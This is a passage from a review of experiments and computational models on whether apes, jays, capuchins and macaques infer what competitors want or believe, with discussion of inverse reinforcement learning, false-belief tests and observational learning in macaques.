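
Even a correct prediction on that trial could have a simpler explanation. The chimpanzee might have learned that animals leave grapes alone after eating a lot of them. It might also assume that the competitor shares its tastes, as chimpanzees seem to do. A good test would use a competitor with different tastes and a food that the chimpanzee had never seen anyone eat too much of.

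### Experiments that resemble the example

Kaminski, Stengelin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding others' preferences*, tested 25 great apes and 71 children in a task much like the one in the first row of the table. A person chose the same food over another six times in a row, then secretly took one of the two. The participant could choose either of the cups for those two foods or a third cup, which always held a food the participant liked moderately well. One person shared the participant's favourite food, and another favoured the food the participant liked least.

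Children in Germany, Namibia and Samoa chose the safe cup on 60% to 80% of trials when their opponent shared their tastes, and on 18% to 33% when their opponent did not. Chimpanzees chose it on 4% and 12% of trials, respectively. Apes of all four species mostly chose the cup where their favourite food had been, whoever they were playing. They understood the safe cup, because in training they chose it immediately after seeing someone take their favourite. But a favourite food is probably easier to ignore when they have seen it taken.

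The children could have succeeded without inferring values, just by counting what each person took, because the same two foods appeared in the demonstration and the test. The chimpanzees that faced virtual competitors had a harder test, because they had never seen a competitor with both kinds of prey in front of it.

Apes may also learn something about another individual and fail to use it when competing. Rapport Munro and colleagues describe an experiment by Keupp and Herrmann in which chimpanzees watched one chimpanzee succeed at a puzzle box and another fail. The observers immediately chose to work with the skilled one. When an unskilled one would have been more useful to them in a competition, they chose it only after working with both.

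The best example of a sated competitor comes from jays, birds that hide food and steal what others have hidden. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* (Ostojić, Legg and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with two species. Jays that had eaten plenty of one food were less inclined to steal it. When another jay was watching, the birds hid relatively more of the food that the watcher had just eaten, but they did this just as much when they had not seen it eat. They were probably responding to something in the watcher's behaviour while they hid the food, and did not need to work out what it wanted from what it had eaten. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches* describes later experiments that varied both what the watcher wanted and what it could see. The jays showed little sign of using either.

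For monkeys, the evidence comes from studies of food sharing. Hattori and colleagues had found that capuchin monkeys shared less with a partner they had just seen eating. Schino, Francesconi and Addessi (2025), in *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, tried to confirm this with 12 pairings of capuchins. For three minutes, the partner had banana, carrot or nothing to eat, either in view of the other monkey or behind an opaque partition. The other monkey then received apple, which the partner could reach for through a wire mesh. The amount of apple the partner got was not affected by what it had eaten or by whether the other monkey could see it eat.

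This result counts against the earlier finding, but the experiment is a weak test of value inference. The partner ate banana or carrot and then reached for apple, so it may still have wanted the apple. Feeding the partner apple beforehand would have been closer to the case of the bowl of grapes. The opaque partition is worth keeping, because an effect that appears only when the monkey has seen the meal can't come from the partner's behaviour afterwards.

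### Payoffs in the k-ToM models

A 1-ToM player infers what its opponent expects and how it learns, but not what it wants. The researchers specify the opponent's payoffs, which stay the same throughout the game. The competitive and cooperative versions differ only in their payoff tables.

The step closest to value inference in the hiding-game models is the choice between these tables, which the researchers make rather than the animal. When a cooperative model fits an ape's choices best, this suggests that the ape assumes the caregiver is helping. The model includes no process by which the ape could have formed that assumption or could revise it.

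An ape that could infer the caregiver's aims would start out unsure and learn from each trial. Suppose it thinks the caregiver is equally likely to be helping or competing, and is in either case a 0-ToM player with a learning rate of 0.2 and β = 5. The ape searches the left hand on the first trial. On the second, a competing caregiver would put the food on the right with probability 73%, and a helpful one with probability 27%. If the food is on the right, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the caregiver is competing from 50% to 73%. If the ape searches the left hand again and the food is also on the right on the third trial, the probability rises to 94%.

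A real caregiver's choices would be less clear, and the ape would also have to estimate how the caregiver learns. But each ape had up to eight sessions against the two programs that adapted to it, which should have been enough to notice that the caregiver was not helping. If the apes did keep expecting help, they were not revising their view of the caregiver's aims in this way.

The models also cannot separate how much an opponent cares about winning from how randomly it chooses, because doubling the payoffs in the softmax rule has exactly the same effect as doubling β. A 1-ToM player therefore cannot distinguish an opponent that chooses carefully from one that is hungry and so cares more about winning.

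### Why choices alone cannot reveal both beliefs and values

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding rewards that would explain observed actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with rewards and finds the actions that earn them. Researchers use it to estimate what animals want. An animal trying to work out what a competitor wants faces the same problem.

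The main difficulty is that a choice depends on both what an individual wants and what it believes. Suppose the grape and the carrot are now in two closed boxes, and b is the probability the competitor assigns to the grape being in the left one. To the competitor, the left box is worth bG + (1 − b)C and the right box is worth (1 − b)G + bC. The difference is

(2b − 1)(G − C)

If the competitor chooses the left box 80% of the time, this product must be 1.39. But many combinations of belief and preference give that result:

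- The competitor is sure the grape is on the left, and prefers grapes by 1.39.
- It is 75% sure the grape is on the left, and prefers grapes by 2.77.
- It is sure the grape is on the right, and prefers carrots by 1.39.

Watching more choices between these boxes would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would never separate its two parts.

When animals interact, the relevant beliefs include what each expects the others to do. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method for estimating the rewards of several interacting animals from recordings of their movements. They fix the animals' beliefs by assuming that each animal's expectations match what the others actually tend to do. The method then looks for rewards that make the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives. Even with beliefs fixed, more than one set of rewards can fit, so Zhang and colleagues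 claim only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour. They leave estimating beliefs and rewards together to future work.

The method was tested on simulated games with known rewards. When players could move in any direction, the correlation between true and estimated rewards averaged 0.83 in a cooperative game. In a competitive game, it was 0.72 for one player and only 0.34 for the other.

The method was also applied to pairs of mice that had to meet in the same zone to earn a reward. One mouse in each pair tended to lead and the other to follow. The method estimated that followers valued being close to the other mouse more than leaders did (p = 0.026, five pairs). But being close was also part of how the mice earned their reward, so followers did not necessarily enjoy company more.

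Researchers would risk misreading an ape's choices in the hiding game if they assumed that its expectations were accurate. For example, an ape might keep searching the left hand because it wrongly expects a helpful caregiver to put the food there. If researchers assumed that the ape correctly expected the food to be on the right, they would need another explanation for its choices and might conclude that it prefers the stone.

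A better solution is to measure beliefs separately, which is easier with people. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and another player. The other player could not respond, so the chooser had nothing to predict. In other rounds, people predicted someone else's choices. The researchers could use people's choices to estimate what they wanted, and their predictions to estimate what they thought others wanted.

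Even without beliefs to account for, several motives could explain a choice. If a person turns down 4 points for themselves and 1 for the other player, and chooses 3 each instead, they might care about the other player's points or might dislike being ahead. Offering them either 2 for themselves and 5 for the other player, or 3 each, could help distinguish these motives. Someone who values the other player's points at 60% of their own would pick the first option, because it is worth 5 to them and the second is worth 4.8. Someone who only dislikes being ahead would pick 3 each. Stanley and colleagues varied the points at random to include many such contrasts.

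In one Bayesian model, an observer starts with a range of possible values for each motive. After every choice, the observer gives more weight to the values that made that choice likely. The model predicted people's guesses better than non-Bayesian models or models that sort others into types such as selfish or generous. It is a much fuller form of value inference than any model researchers have fitted to a non-human primate's choices in a competitive game.

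Monkeys and apes cannot report their predictions in words, so experimenters have to change either what a competitor wants or where it thinks the food is, while keeping the other constant. They can change what the competitor wants by feeding it, or make its belief wrong by moving the food while it is away.

### Predicting an action from a false belief

In a false-belief test, the other individual's desire is obvious and the observer has to work out its belief. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic version for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Children who understand false beliefs say that Sally will look in the basket. They need to know that Sally wants the marble, but not how much she wants it.

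Apes have passed false-belief tests that recorded where they looked. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes one in which they looked more at the box where an actor wrongly believed an object to be. The evidence for macaques is mixed. According to *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, experiments that measured whether macaques looked longer at unexpected actions found no sign that they attributed false beliefs to others. But Taniuchi and colleagues cite Hayashi and colleagues (2020) as evidence that monkeys can attribute beliefs and predict others' actions.

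Taniuchi and colleagues argue that inferring a belief and inferring the value of a reward are probably different abilities. If so, that evidence does not conflict with their conclusion that monkeys compare rewards without inferring what those rewards are worth to others. The distinction is reasonable, because a monkey could expect someone to look in the wrong box without being able to tell a thirsty partner from one that had just drunk.

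### Learning about the world from another's rewards

A monkey can also use another's rewards to learn about its surroundings. In *Evidence accumulation from experience and observation in the cingulate cortex*, Chen, Radkani and colleagues (2026) studied this in two macaques that sat side by side and watched identical screens. On each trial, each monkey chose one of two arenas, only one of which could produce juice. The computer then picked one monkey at random to play, while the other watched and got no juice. The player caught tokens falling through its chosen arena, and in the correct arena each token had a 15% chance of earning juice. After 10 to 25 trials, the correct arena changed without warning.

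Suppose a monkey is 90% sure that the left arena is correct, and its partner catches eight tokens there without earning juice. This would happen with probability 0.85⁸, or 27%, in the correct arena and always in the wrong one. The monkey's confidence should fall to 71%, and to 40% after a second such trial. It should then switch to the arena on the right. The calculation would be the same if the monkey had caught the tokens itself, and it does not depend on how much the partner likes juice.

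The monkeys learned from their partner's trials. They chose the correct arena about 79% and 80% of the time, compared with 75% and 71% for simulated players that ignored those trials. But they were less likely to switch after watching their partner fail than after failing themselves. Chen and colleagues found a weaker form of the same bias in people.

They also recorded from 1,628 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex. About 55% responded to whether the monkey's own play had earned juice, and 29% to whether its partner's had. Some neurons responded more strongly after two failures in a row than after one, and most of these were sensitive to failures the monkey had only watched. Neurons that respond to a partner's reward may therefore track which arena yields juice rather than what the reward means to the partner.

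The partner's choice of arena was another clue. After the two monkeys chose different arenas, one of them was more likely to switch if it had been the player. That monkey may have taken its partner's choice as a sign of which arena the partner thought was correct. Since both monkeys wanted juice, it could have done so without estimating how much its partner valued the juice. It could also have learned that a disagreement often means the correct arena has changed, without considering what its partner thought.
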